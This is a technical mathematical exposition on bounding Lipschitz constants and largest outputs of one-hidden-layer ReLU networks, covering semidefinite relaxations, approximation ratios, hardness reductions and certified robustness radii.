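Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana use this description to prove that the two constants are equal for Euclidean perturbations. Their proof works for every p and generalizes the argument for absolute-value networks in the previous section. Suppose z is a point of Z with the largest q-norm, R. Some x of p-norm 1 satisfies z·x = R, so f(x) is at least R. Since f(0) = 0, the true constant is at least R, which is the formal constant.

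The missing patterns do not change the maximum norm, because the gradients are exactly the vertices of Z and a norm always reaches its maximum over a polytope at a vertex. If no aᵢ·x is zero, the gradient at x is the sum of the aᵢ with aᵢ·x > 0. This sum is the unique point of Z farthest in the direction x, so it is a vertex. Conversely, every vertex is the farthest point for some open set of directions, so it is the gradient at some x. In the running example, Z is a regular hexagon with vertices ±w₁, ±w₂ and ±w₃. The patterns "all on" and "all off" both give the centre of the hexagon. No open set of inputs produces either pattern, because the three numbers wᵢ·x add up to zero.

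Biases do not change the result. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, point out that setting them to zero leaves the Lipschitz constant of a same-sign network unchanged. One way to see this is that, as t grows, f(tx)/t approaches the value of the bias-free network at x, because each bias contributes at most |uᵢbᵢ|/t to the difference. The slopes of the bias-free network are therefore limits of slopes of f, so the Lipschitz constant of f is at least that of the bias-free network, which already equals the formal one. If all output weights are negative, the same reasoning applies to −f.

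The ratio theorems therefore hold for the true Lipschitz constant of every same-sign network, with any number of neurons and any biases. The support-function proof also shows that, when the network has no biases, this constant equals the network's largest output over the unit ball, which connects it to the problem in the next section.

For same-sign networks, rounding a semidefinite solution also gives a lower bound on the true constant. Suppose rounding returns a pattern with gradient g, possibly one that no input produces. Let x have p-norm 1 and satisfy g·x = ‖g‖_q, and consider the pattern in which exactly the neurons with aᵢ·x > 0 are on. Its gradient is the point of Z farthest in the direction x, so its inner product with x, and hence its norm, is at least ‖g‖_q. If no aᵢ·x is zero, the input tx produces this pattern for all large enough t. If some aᵢ·x is zero, a tiny change to x fixes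 this.

These networks are called input-convex neural networks, and Das and colleagues mention their use in optimal control, optimal transport and convex optimization. The difference between two of a classifier's scores usually has output weights of both signs, so this case does not cover it.

### Tents: a gap that grows with the network

With mixed signs, three neurons can form a tent:

T(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2).

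It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, returns to 0 at x = 2 and is zero everywhere else. Place k tents side by side without overlap:

f(x) = T(x) + T(x − 3) + … + T(x − 3(k − 1)).

The slope of f is always 1, −1 or 0, so its true constant is 1. Each tent uses three of the 3k neurons, with slopes 1, −2 and 1. The formal constant allows a pattern in which the two outer neurons of every tent are on and all middle neurons are off, which gives a total slope of 2k. The negative slopes add up to −2k, so no pattern has a steeper slope, and the formal constant is 2k.

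The semidefinite relaxation does not contribute to this gap. With a single input, B is one row of numbers, and the Euclidean program maximizes half the length of the sum of the Bᵢvᵢ. The best choice makes all the vectors parallel, and signs can achieve the same value, so the semidefinite bound equals the formal constant, 2k. For k = 100, this bound certifies 1/200 of the radius that the true constant would certify.

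Rounding cannot detect this gap, but a linear program can check whether a given pattern occurs. Froese and colleagues use one that maximizes a number t between 0 and 1 subject to

sᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) ≥ t for every neuron i,

where sᵢ is 1 for a neuron that should be on and −1 for one that should be off. If the optimum is positive, some input produces the pattern, and the norm of its gradient is a lower bound on the true constant. Comparing this number with the semidefinite bound then limits the total looseness for the network at hand, including the gap between the two constants. For the tents, the program fails: the last neuron is on only if x > 3k − 1, while the middle neuron of the first tent is off only if x < 1. A failure says little about other patterns, since a different one might occur and be almost as steep.

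### What the biases decide

Changing only the biases of the tent network can move its true Lipschitz constant from 0 to 2k. If all biases are zero, the three neurons of each tent cancel and the function is zero. If the biases make all 2k outer neurons turn on before any middle neuron does, the slope rises to 2k before it falls, so the true constant equals the formal one.

Kuang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for both ReLU and tanh. They construct networks with one input and m hidden neurons whose norm product is of order m. Changing only the biases can move the true constant from 0 to order m. They explain that the biases determine whether the neurons reach their steepest slopes in the same place or far apart and with opposite signs. Semidefinite methods ignore the biases, so they have to allow for the worst case.

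For a network with one hidden layer, the formal constant is the largest true Lipschitz constant that the same weights can have with any biases. Some activation pattern gives the gradient with the largest norm. If every neuron that is on in this pattern gets a large positive bias and every other neuron a large negative one, inputs near zero produce the pattern. The true constant then equals the formal constant, which doesn't depend on the biases. A sound bound therefore has to use the biases to get below the formal constant. Among sound bounds computed from the weights alone, the semidefinite ones are within a factor of √(π/2) or K_G of the best possible.

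Kuang and colleagues draw a different conclusion and change the network instead. Since sin(x + b) = cos b · sin x + sin b · cos x, a layer that computes both the sine and the cosine of each neuron's input doesn't need biases, because the output weights can replace them. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana cite the paper under an earlier title, *Demystifying Lipschitz Verification*, and describe it as a study of reachability barriers and failures of semidefinite bounds. The current version uses these failures mainly to motivate its new architecture.

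Dropping the biases from a ReLU network does not remove the gap between the formal and true Lipschitz constants. A network of 3k neurons that sums k tents of width 1/k on the interval from 0 to 1 can be made bias-free by turning each threshold c into a weight on a second input y, so that ReLU(x − c) becomes ReLU(x − cy). On the two sides of a tent that runs from a to e, the gradient is (1, −a) or (−1, e) for positive y, and (1, −e) or (−1, a) for negative y. Everywhere else it is zero, so its length is never more than √2. But the activation pattern with each tent's two outer neurons on and its middle neuron off gives a gradient whose first coordinate is 2k. The formal Euclidean constant is therefore at least √2·k times the true one.

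The true constant can also jump when the weights barely change. In the example of k tents on the line, giving each neuron its own extra input with weight 0.001 makes the weight vectors linearly independent. Every pattern then occurs, and the true constant rises from 1 to at least 2k. The same happens for any nonzero weight, however small. For k = 100, the steepest slope occurs only where some extra input exceeds 100,000 in absolute value. The ratio theorem now covers the true constant, but the certified radius is as small as before for inputs of ordinary size.

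### Approximating the true constant with mixed signs

Froese and colleagues prove that computing the true constant of a network with one hidden layer exactly is NP-hard for every input norm. Their proof uses tents to look for a clique, a set of vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another. Each vertex has one of k colours, and the clique must contain one vertex of each colour. Each vertex also has a number, chosen so that all pairwise sums differ. The network has one input per colour, and for each colour a row of narrow tents marks the vertices, with one tent at each vertex's number. For each pair of colours, another row marks the edges, with one tent wherever the sum of the two inputs equals the sum of the numbers of two joined vertices. Because the pairwise sums differ, each sum identifies one edge.

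This gives T = k + k(k − 1)/2 rows of tents, and some input lies on a tent in every row exactly when the graph contains the clique. An extra input y shifts all the others by Ty, so changing y moves along every row at once and the slopes add up. If there is a clique, some gradient has norm at least 8T². If there is none, at every input at least one row is flat, and every gradient has norm at most 8T² − 8.

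The formal constant of this network is at least 16T times the total number of vertices and edges, whether or not there is a clique. For three colours, 30 vertices and 100 edges, it is at least 12,480, while the true constant is at most 336. A good approximation of the formal constant therefore does not help determine whether there is a clique.

The two cases differ by only one part in T², so the proof rules out ratios only up to 1 + 1/(T² − 1), which approaches 1 as k grows. The previous section's limits are stronger, and they apply here because same-sign networks are a special case of networks with arbitrary signs.

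In the other direction, a short argument yields a ratio that grows with the number of neurons. Neurons that switch at the same hyperplane can be merged into one, because ReLU(−t) = ReLU(t) − t, and the leftover linear terms add up to a single linear function. Suppose that m neurons with distinct hyperplanes remain, with weight vectors wᵢ and output weights cᵢ. Crossing only the hyperplane of neuron i changes the gradient by cᵢwᵢ, so the gradient on one of its two sides has norm at least ½‖cᵢwᵢ‖_q. The true constant L is therefore at least half of each ‖cᵢwᵢ‖_q. It is also at least ‖g‖_q, where g is the gradient at any chosen input. Every other gradient differs from g by a sum of some of the jumps ±cᵢwᵢ, so

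L ≤ ‖g‖_q + ‖c₁w₁‖_q + … + ‖cₘwₘ‖_q ≤ (2m + 1)L.

The sum in the middle takes little time to compute and has ratio 2m + 1. After merging, the formal constant (with the linear function included) also lies between L and (2m + 1)L, by the same argument. The tents show that the ratio can grow with m, since their formal constant is two thirds of the number of neurons times the true constant.

Any-factor hardness is therefore impossible for the true constant of a network with one hidden layer, unless P = NP. Froese and colleagues prove it for two hidden layers. Merging neurons shows whether a network with one hidden layer computes a constant function, but deciding this is already hard with two. Wang and colleagues cite Jordan and Dimakis's hardness of approximation result without stating the depth, but that result also concerns two hidden layers, so it does not conflict with the ratio theorems.

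For Euclidean and max-norm perturbations, this leaves a wide range of possible approximation ratios, from a constant just above 1 to a factor proportional to the number of neurons. The 2026 hardness proofs leave open whether a constant-ratio algorithm exists for networks with mixed signs.

### Few inputs: listing gradients and nets of directions

With few inputs, far fewer activation patterns occur than the 2ⁿ conceivable ones. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana quote the classical bound that a zonotope with n generators in d dimensions has at most

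2 × (the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n − 1, j) for j from 0 to d − 1)

vertices. In the plane this is 2n, which gives the six corners of the hexagon for the running example. With 100 neurons and three inputs it is 9,902, and a computer can list all the vertices and compute the largest norm exactly. With 256 neurons and ten inputs, the bound already exceeds 2 × 10¹⁶. Only the dimension of the space that the aᵢ span matters for the count, so a network with many inputs and a weight matrix of rank three is as easy as one with three inputs.

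Same-sign networks allow faster exact methods for two input norms. At p = 1, the formula from the previous section gives the formal constant and hence the true one. At p = ∞, the 1-norm of z is the maximum of c·z over all sign vectors c with d entries, so the constant is the largest value of the bias-free network at the 2ᵈ corners of the cube with coordinates ±1. In the running example, the max-norm constant is 1.366, attained at the corner (1, 1). The running time is 2ᵈ times a polynomial, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d, as Froese and colleagues show for input-convex networks of any depth.

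For Euclidean perturbations, a finite set of directions gives an approximation. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana choose a net, a set of unit vectors such that every unit vector lies within a distance ρ of one of them, with ρ² at most 2ε/(1 + ε). For each u in the net, they switch on the neurons with aᵢ·u > 0 and compute the length of the resulting gradient. The largest length found is at least R/(1 + ε), where R is the true constant. To see why, let z be the longest point of Z and u the net vector nearest to z/R. The gradient for u is the point of Z farthest in the direction u, so its length is at least

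u·z = R(1 − ½|u − z/R|²) ≥ R(1 − ρ²/2) ≥ R/(1 + ε).

Multiplying the result by 1 + ε gives a sound bound with approximation ratio 1 + ε. In the plane, 23 equally spaced directions are enough for an error of one percent, regardless of the number of neurons. In d dimensions the number of directions is (1/ε)^O(d), so for fixed d and ε the running time is polynomial in the size of the network.

Two randomized schemes work for every norm. The first, which Froese and colleagues credit to Vladimir Shenmaier (2018), runs in (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ times polynomial time. Their own scheme shrinks the network first. A bias-free same-sign network is the sum of a linear function and the terms ½|aᵢ·x|. Random sampling with suitable weights replaces the n absolute values with about d log d/ε² of them and, with high probability, changes their sum by a factor of at most 1 + ε at every x. The smaller zonotope has few enough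 vertices to list. This scheme has a longer worst-case running time than Shenmaier's, but Froese and colleagues suggest that it may be faster in practice.

Both schemes allow any norm, so they cover input norms with p between 1 and 2. For these norms, no efficient algorithm has a constant approximation ratio when the number of inputs is unlimited, but any accuracy is achievable when the number of inputs is fixed.

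### Why low dimension does not make exact computation easy

Listing the vertices takes time of order n^(d−1). At the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), Froese, Hertrich and two colleagues asked whether the exponent has to grow with d. Several groups answered in 2026 that it does, for every rational p strictly between 1 and ∞. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana settled p = 2. Das and colleagues covered the whole range, as did Cao, Qi and Wang independently. Das and colleagues also report a proof for p = 2 that an AI pipeline found.

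A same-sign network is convex and so cannot form tents. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana instead use polygons to encode choices. They place m points on a half circle and take these and their m opposite points as the corners of a polygon. The polygon is, up to a shift, the zonotope generated by half of its edge vectors. All corners are equally far from the centre, and every other sum of edge vectors has a squared distance smaller by a fraction of at least 1/(6(m² + 1)²). Maximizing the norm therefore forces the choice of one corner or its opposite, and the corner represents a vertex or an edge of a graph.

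Each polygon encodes one choice. The proof reduces from the problem of deciding whether a larger graph contains a pattern with k vertices, using one polygon for each vertex and each edge of the pattern. Extra input coordinates carry a label for every choice. When two choices share a block of coordinates, the sum of their labels has the greatest possible length only if the choices agree. The largest squared norm equals a known number T if the graph contains the pattern, and is at most T − δ otherwise. The construction needs only 11k + 1 inputs, so an algorithm that is fixed-parameter tractable in d would make the graph problem, which is W[1]-hard, fixed-parameter tractable in k. The problem remains hard even if all weights are integers and each neuron has at most nine nonzero weights.

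Das and colleagues start from the clique problem with k colours and need only 2k inputs, and this smaller dimension gives a sharper limit. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can have a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than d, so listing the vertices is essentially optimal. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana's construction leaves a logarithmic gap in the exponent.

The size of δ also limits the approximation schemes. Both T and 1/δ grow only polynomially with the size of the graph, so an accuracy of ε = δ/(16T) distinguishes the two cases while keeping 1/ε polynomial. A scheme whose running time is any function of d times a polynomial in the input size and 1/ε would therefore solve the graph problem too quickly. The power of 1/ε must grow with d, as it does for the net of directions. Froese and colleagues report that Cao, Qi and Wang rule out any dependence of the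 form (1/ε)^o(d) under the Exponential Time Hypothesis and give a deterministic scheme whose running time has the factor (1/ε)^((d−1)/2).

The semidefinite bound has a fixed approximation ratio, but its running time is polynomial in both the number of inputs and the number of neurons. For same-sign networks and Euclidean perturbations, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Ratio to the true constant | Running time |
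|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 | polynomial in n and d |
| Net of directions | 1 + ε | (1/ε)^O(d) × polynomial |
| Listing all vertices | 1 (exact) | n^(d−1) × polynomial |

For two or three inputs, the net of directions is simpler and more accurate than the semidefinite program. For images of 784 pixels, a net would need more than 10¹⁷⁰ directions to guarantee the semidefinite ratio of 1.253, because each direction covers so little of the sphere.

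With mixed signs, a net of directions does not work, because the gradient depends on where the input lies and not only on its direction. Listing the linear regions still works, in time of order nᵈ. For same-sign networks, the net achieves the ratio 1 + ε for every ε, in time equal to some function of d and 1/ε times a polynomial in the network's size. The clique construction of Froese and colleagues rules out an algorithm with this ratio and running time for mixed signs. The construction has k + 1 inputs, and the accuracy needed to detect the clique, about 1/T², depends only on k, so such an algorithm would make the W[1]-hard clique problem fixed-parameter tractable.

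## Bounding a network's largest output

Certifying an image directly requires an upper bound on the maximum of f, the rival class's score minus the winner's, over a ball of inputs around the image. For a network with one hidden layer, this maximum can be approximated within the same ratios as the formal Lipschitz constant if all output weights are positive, there are no biases and the ball is centred at zero. Biases in the hidden neurons can make a constant ratio impossible. Subtracting a constant from the output or having a few negative output weights can rule out every finite ratio, unless P = NP.

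### Where the Lipschitz ratios carry over

If the output weights are positive and there are no biases, f(x) is the largest value of z·x over the points z of a zonotope, as the previous section showed. Let x range over the ball ‖x‖ₚ ≤ r. For a fixed z, the best x gives r‖z‖_q, so

largest output on the ball = r × formal Lipschitz constant.

The argument works because the activation pattern and the input are both chosen to maximize the output, so the order of the choices does not matter. One can pick any pattern first, including one that no input produces, and then find the best input for it.

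Multiplying the semidefinite bounds by r therefore bounds the largest output within a factor of √(π/2) on Euclidean balls and K_G on cubes. In the running example, the largest output on the unit disc is 1 and the bound is 1.061. On the square with coordinates between −1 and 1, the largest output is 1.366 and the bound is 1.5. The hardness limits also apply to the largest output, because the absolute-value networks used to prove them have positive output weights and no biases. For input norms strictly between 1 and 2, no efficient method has a constant ratio unless P = NP.

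At p = 1 the problem is easy even with biases and an arbitrary centre x̂. A network with positive output weights is convex, and a convex function reaches its maximum over a polytope at a corner. The 1-norm ball has only 2d corners, which lie at distance r from x̂ along the coordinate axes, so evaluating f at each one gives the exact maximum.

### Biases in the hidden neurons

For image inputs, the ball is centred at an image x̂ rather than at the origin. If x = x̂ + δ, neuron i receives the input wᵢ·δ + (wᵢ·x̂ + bᵢ), so moving the centre of the ball has the same effect as changing the biases. Biases do not affect the Lipschitz constant of a same-sign network, but they can greatly affect its largest output.

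Let βᵢ = uᵢ(wᵢ·x̂ + bᵢ), and let aᵢ = uᵢwᵢ as before. For a max-norm ball of radius r and positive output weights, the largest output is the maximum of

r‖y₁a₁ + … + yₙaₙ‖₁ + y₁β₁ + … + yₙβₙ

over all activation patterns y. If no βᵢ is negative, which means that no neuron is strictly below its threshold at the centre, the ratio K_G survives. The expression is then the 1-norm of a sum of longer vectors, each of which consists of raᵢ with βᵢ appended. Its maximum is the formal constant of a network with one more input.

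Neurons that are off at the centre can encode much harder problems. Given a graph with n vertices, we can build a network with one input and one neuron for each vertex, and all output weights equal to 1. The neuron for vertex v applies the ReLU to its own input x_v, minus the sum of the inputs of v's neighbours, minus the number of those neighbours. On the cube with coordinates between −1 and 1, it outputs at most 1, and reaches 1 only if x_v is 1 and every neighbour's input is −1. It is on only if x_v exceeds each neighbour's input by more than 1, so two neighbouring vertices cannot both have their neurons on.

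The largest output of this network is the size of the graph's largest independent set, a set of vertices with no edges between them. The network attains it when the inputs are 1 on such a set and −1 elsewhere. David Zuckerman, building on work by Johan Håstad, proved that approximating this size within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard for every ε > 0. A ratio of n is easy to achieve for any same-sign network without an offset, because each neuron's largest contribution on its own is easy to compute. The sum of these contributions is an upper bound on f, and f reaches at least the largest of them. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a much better ratio for same-sign networks with biases.

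### A constant subtracted from the output

For a classifier, the value of f at the centre of the ball is minus the margin, and the question is whether f stays below zero throughout the ball. Let h be a network with positive output weights and no biases, and let θ be a constant. If the largest value of h on the ball is M, then the largest value of h(x) − θ is M − θ.

The approximation ratio for the semidefinite bound on M no longer holds once we subtract θ. In the running example on the unit disc, M = 1 and the bound is 1.061. With θ = 0.99, the largest output is 0.01 and the bound is 0.071, about seven times as large. With θ = 1.03, the output is negative on the whole disc, but the bound is still positive, so it can't certify that the output is negative.

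A better algorithm cannot avoid this, because any method with a finite ratio c for such networks could be used to compute M to any accuracy. The ratio has to hold only for θ ≤ M, where the largest output is not negative. For each θ, starting with θ = 0, the method returns a number U with M − θ ≤ U ≤ c(M − θ). Since U/c is at most M − θ, we can raise θ by U/c without exceeding M. Since U is at least M − θ, each such step shrinks the remaining distance M − θ to at most 1 − 1/c of its previous size.

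In the network from the hardness proof for MAXCUT, the largest output on the cube is the number of edges in a maximum cut, which is an integer. For a graph with 1,000 edges and a method with the poor ratio c = 10, 66 rounds reduce the distance below 1, so rounding θ up to the next integer gives the exact size of the maximum cut. Therefore, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can have a finite ratio for convex networks with an offset. The same holds on Euclidean balls. In the construction of Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, the squared maximum either equals a known number or is smaller by a polynomially small relative amount, so a moderate number of rounds distinguishes the two cases.

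### Negative output weights

A neuron with a positive output weight contributes the maximum of yᵢaᵢ·x over slopes yᵢ between 0 and 1. A neuron with a negative output weight contributes a minimum over its slope instead. The largest output is the maximum, over inputs x and the slopes of the positive neurons, of the minimum over the slopes of the negative neurons. We can no longer fix the whole activation pattern before choosing x, because x now determines which negative neurons are on.

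The running example with a penalty added makes this concrete:

f_s(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + ReLU(w₂·x) + ReLU(w₃·x) − s(|x₁| + |x₂|).

This network has seven neurons, two for each absolute value, and no biases. On the unit circle, the first three terms add up to at most 1 and |x₁| + |x₂| is at least 1. Both sums equal 1 at x = (1, 0), so the largest output on the unit disc is 1 − s for s between 0 and 1, and 0 for larger s. The formal Lipschitz constant increases with s. At s = 1 it is about 2.39, because it includes a pattern in which the penalty's slope adds to the slope of the first three terms. The product of the radius and the formal constant is also about 2.39 for this s, although the network is never positive.

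The first three terms of f_s are the support function of a zonotope, the regular hexagon with vertices ±w₁, ±w₂ and ±w₃. The penalty is the support function of another zonotope, the square with corners (±s, ±s). At s = 1 the square is just large enough to contain the hexagon.

The same holds for every network with one hidden layer and no biases. Let Z₊ be the zonotope generated by the vectors aᵢ of the neurons with positive output weights, and let Z₋ be the zonotope generated by the vectors −aᵢ of the neurons with negative output weights. Then f(x) is the support function of Z₊ minus that of Z₋. If Z₋ contains Z₊, f is never positive. If some point z of Z₊ lies outside Z₋, a hyperplane separates z from Z₋, so in some direction x, z·x exceeds the maximum of y·x over all y in Z₋, and f(x) is positive. The network is therefore positive for some input exactly when Z₊ does not lie inside Z₋.

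### The spike construction

Froese and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for networks with one hidden layer, approximating the largest output over a polyhedron within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. They later showed that the problem is also W[1]-hard in the number of inputs.

The proof uses the T rows of tents from the previous section, one row for each colour and one for each pair of colours, which were used to detect a clique. Here the tents' heights matter, not their slopes, and every tent has height 1. If the graph has the clique, the input that encodes it puts every row at the top of a tent, so the output is T.

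If the output exceeds T − 1 at some point, no row is zero there. Each input then lies within 1/8 of some vertex's number, because the tents for vertices are that narrow, so the sum of any two inputs lies within 1/4 of the sum of their vertices' numbers. The row for that pair of colours is positive there only if an edge joins the two vertices, so the chosen vertices form a clique. The largest output is therefore T if there is a clique and at most T − 1 otherwise.

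The largest output is T in one case and at most T − 1 in the other, a narrow relative gap of 1/T. Subtracting T − 1 from the output changes these values to 1 and at most 0, so any method with a finite approximation ratio would distinguish the two cases. The search can be limited to a box whose side length grows with the cube of the number of vertices.

The construction also works without biases. Froese and colleagues turn every threshold into a weight on an extra input y, as in the bias-free tents of the previous section, and multiply the output constant by |y|. At y = 1 this gives the original network, and at other positive y it gives a scaled copy with the same signs. For negative y, the identity ReLU(−t) = ReLU(t) − t introduces extra linear terms, but these sum to zero because the slopes and thresholds of the three neurons in each tent cancel. The function therefore takes the same values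 at mirrored points. At y = 0 the tents vanish. The new network is therefore positive somewhere exactly when the old one is.

A network without biases scales with its input, so if it is positive anywhere, it is positive somewhere in every ball around zero. The largest output on such a ball is either 0 or positive, and telling these cases apart is NP-hard. Approximating the largest output within any factor is therefore NP-hard on balls of every norm, without any offset, when the output weights have mixed signs. This includes p = 1, where the problem is easy for positive output weights.

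Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification is coNP-hard, meaning that finding a counterexample is NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. This holds for any input set that contains an open set. When the network has few inputs, listing its linear regions and solving a linear program in each still gives the exact maximum.

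### Containment up to a scale factor

Containment also has a version in which a ratio makes sense, which is to find the smallest factor s by which Z₋ must be enlarged to contain Z₊. For the network, s is the smallest factor by which the negative output weights must be multiplied so that the output is never positive. In the example with the hexagon and the unit square, s is 1.

This factor is a ratio of two support functions, so no subtraction can bring it close to zero. According to Froese and colleagues, Kulmburg and Althoff showed in 2021 that containment amounts to maximizing a norm whose unit ball is a zonotope. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana report that Eisenbrand and colleagues (2026) gave polynomial-time approximations for containment problems, with approximation ratios that depend on the dimension.

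If both zonotopes are centred at zero, the little Grothendieck inequality gives such a ratio. The support function of Z₋ is then a sum of absolute values of linear functions. By a 1978 theorem of D. R. Lewis, there is an efficiently computable Euclidean norm E such that the support function always lies between E(x) and √d·E(x). Replacing the support function of Z₋ by E turns the quotient into a Euclidean Lipschitz constant after a linear change of coordinates. The semidefinite program approximates this constant within √(π/2), and the replacement introduces at most another factor of √d. The total ratio is √(πd/2), which is about 1.8 for d = 2 inputs and 35 for d = 784.

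### Quadratic constraints for each ReLU

The programs so far use only the weights, so they give the same bound for every image. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, relax the maximization over one particular ball. They describe each neuron exactly by three conditions. The output z of a ReLU with input t satisfies

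z ≥ 0, z ≥ t and z(z − t) = 0.

The last condition forces z to be 0 or t, and the first two make z the larger of these. All three conditions are linear or quadratic, so a semidefinite relaxation can replace the products with inner products. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) uses the same encoding.

The relaxation replaces the number 1 with a unit vector e, each input coordinate with a vector gⱼ, and each neuron's output with a vector zᵢ. Each vector's inner product with e stands in for the original number. Neuron i's input becomes the vector tᵢ = Wᵢ₁g₁ + … + Wᵢ_dg_d + bᵢe. The condition zᵢ·(zᵢ − tᵢ) = 0 places zᵢ on the sphere whose diameter is the segment from 0 to tᵢ. If the inputs range over a max-norm ball of radius r around x̂, each gⱼ must lie within distance r of x̂ⱼe.

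The program chooses zᵢ to make the objective as large as possible. If neuron i has a positive output weight, the highest point of the sphere in the direction e gives

½(tᵢ·e + |tᵢ|).

If the output weight is positive, the largest possible zᵢ·e equals ReLU(tᵢ·e) when tᵢ is parallel to e and is larger otherwise. If the output weight is negative, the best zᵢ gives exactly ReLU(tᵢ·e). The relaxation therefore overestimates only neurons with positive output weights, and only to the extent that their input vectors have a component perpendicular to e.

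For positive output weights, no biases and a ball centred at zero, this formula turns the relaxation into a program we already have. The length |tᵢ| is the largest inner product of tᵢ with a unit vector vᵢ. Substituting this for r = 1 gives the objective ½ΣBⱼᵢ(gⱼ·vᵢ), with e in the role of v₀. This is the max-norm program for the formal Lipschitz constant. For a Euclidean ball, the condition on the input becomes a limit on the sum of the |gⱼ|², and the same steps lead to the Euclidean program. The 2018 relaxation therefore has ratios K_G and √(π/2) respectively in this case, although the paper does not state them.

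Raghunathan and colleagues compare their relaxation with linear programming, which was the main alternative. The linear program lets each neuron's output lie anywhere between the graph of ReLU and the chord above it, over the range of inputs the neuron can receive. This is tighter than the semidefinite program for a single neuron but often much looser for several, because each output can rise to its chord regardless of the others. In the running example on the square, the linear program gives 1.866, compared with 1.5 for the semidefinite program and an exact value of 1.366.

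Suppose a network has d inputs, n neurons with random weights of +1 and −1, and output weights of 1, and its inputs lie in the cube of radius 1 around zero. The linear program's value is then provably at least nd/2, while the semidefinite value is, with high probability, at most a constant times n√d + d√n. If n and d grow together, the linear bound exceeds the largest output by a factor of order √d or more. The semidefinite bound stays within a factor of K_G of the exact value because these networks have positive output weights and no biases.

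### Where the quadratic relaxation fails

Outside this case, the relaxation has no finite approximation ratio, even for one neuron. Let x range from −2 to 0, so that ReLU(x) is always 0. The relaxation allows a vector of length 1 whose inner product with e is −1/2, and the formula then gives ½(−½ + 1) = ¼, although the true maximum is 0. Checking the neuron's input range shows that it is always off, and adding the linear program's constraints fixes this example.

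The failure is more serious when some output weights are negative. Suppose there are no biases and the ball is centred at zero. Choose all the gⱼ perpendicular to e. Every neuron's input then has inner product 0 with e, so the neurons with negative output weights contribute nothing, while each neuron with a positive weight contributes half the length of its input vector. The relaxed value is therefore at least half of what it would be without the negative neurons, however large their weights are. For the hexagon and the square on the unit disc, the penalty has no effect on the relaxed value.

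| Penalty s | Largest output on the unit disc | Quadratic relaxation | Formal Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.061 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.061 | 1.693 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.061 | 2.394 |

Any-factor hardness implies that every efficient method fails like this on some networks, if P ≠ NP. It does not exclude an additive guarantee, and the formula for the relaxed neuron provides one. Take an optimal relaxed solution and let x be the input with coordinates gⱼ·e, which lies in the ball. If sᵢ is the length of the part of tᵢ perpendicular to e, the relaxation overestimates neuron i's output at x by

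½(√((tᵢ·e)² + sᵢ²) − |tᵢ·e|),

which is at most sᵢ/2, and sᵢ is at most r‖wᵢ‖_q. The relaxed value therefore exceeds the largest output by at most r/2 times the sum of uᵢ‖wᵢ‖_q over the neurons with positive output weights.

For a neuron whose input is far from its threshold, the overestimate is at most sᵢ²/(4|tᵢ·e|), which shrinks with the square of the radius. This may explain why the relaxation can be accurate on a small ball around an image but fails on the hexagon and the square, where the ball's centre lies exactly on every neuron's threshold.

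### Exactness under conditions

Some results show that the quadratic relaxation is exact, but only under conditions on the network and the image. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) studies the smallest perturbation that brings the hidden outputs ReLU(Wx) within a distance ρ of a target vector ẑ. He calls this a least-squares restriction of the usual attack problem, which only requires the wrong class to overtake the right one. In his definition, the relaxation is tight if its only solution consists of parallel vectors, so that the solution gives the best perturbation directly.

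For one neuron with target ẑ = 1, Zhang shows that the relaxation is loose if and only if the starting input x̂ is at most 0 and 1/(1 + |x̂|) ≤ ρ < 1.

Within this band the relaxed distance can be smaller than the exact one by any factor, even though the relaxation is exact on either side. Let x̂ = −1 and ρ = 0.99. To come within 0.99 of the target, ReLU(x) must be at least 0.01, so the exact distance is 1.01. In Zhang's geometric description, the relaxed problem is to find the point on a hyperbola nearest to the starting point, which gives a distance of √(1 − ρ²)·√3 ≈ 0.244. As ρ approaches 1, the relaxed distance shrinks to 0 while the exact distance approaches 1. At ρ = 1 the relaxation is exact again, because the starting input already meets the condition and both distances are 0.

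For one hidden layer, Zhang proves that the relaxation is exact if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the starting image lies within ρ of the target, in which case the distance is zero. The second requires ρ to be smaller than ẑ_min/(2(1 + κ)), where ẑ_min is the smallest entry of the target and κ ≥ 1 measures how far the weight vectors are from being perpendicular and equally long. The second condition also limits how far the neurons' inputs at the starting image may be from the target. Every entry of the target must be positive, meaning all neurons are on at the target. The weight vectors must also be linearly independent, because κ contains the inverse of WWᵀ.

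The theorem does not settle the usual attack problem, which Zhang recovers by letting ρ grow without limit while the target moves away at the same rate. The second condition then fails, because ρ eventually exceeds half of every entry of the target, and the first would hold only if the image were already misclassified. Zhang notes that the relaxation of the usual problem is often loose in practice. His exact solutions of the restricted problem are still useful, since each one is a valid attack and gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified input.

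### Certified radii and the nearest adversarial input

Let m be the margin at an image and F the formal Lipschitz constant of the score difference. An upper bound on F that is at most cF certifies a radius of at least m/(cF), while the largest radius that can be certified using F is m/F. The quantity of interest is the **minimum adversarial distortion** r₀, the distance from the image to the nearest input that changes the prediction. It is at least m/F but can be much larger. For example, suppose the margin is 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − ½) for a single input x, and the image is at x = 0. The margin falls from 1 to ½ as x increases and then stays there, so r₀ is infinite. The true and formal Lipschitz constants are both 1, so even computing them exactly certifies only a radius of 1.

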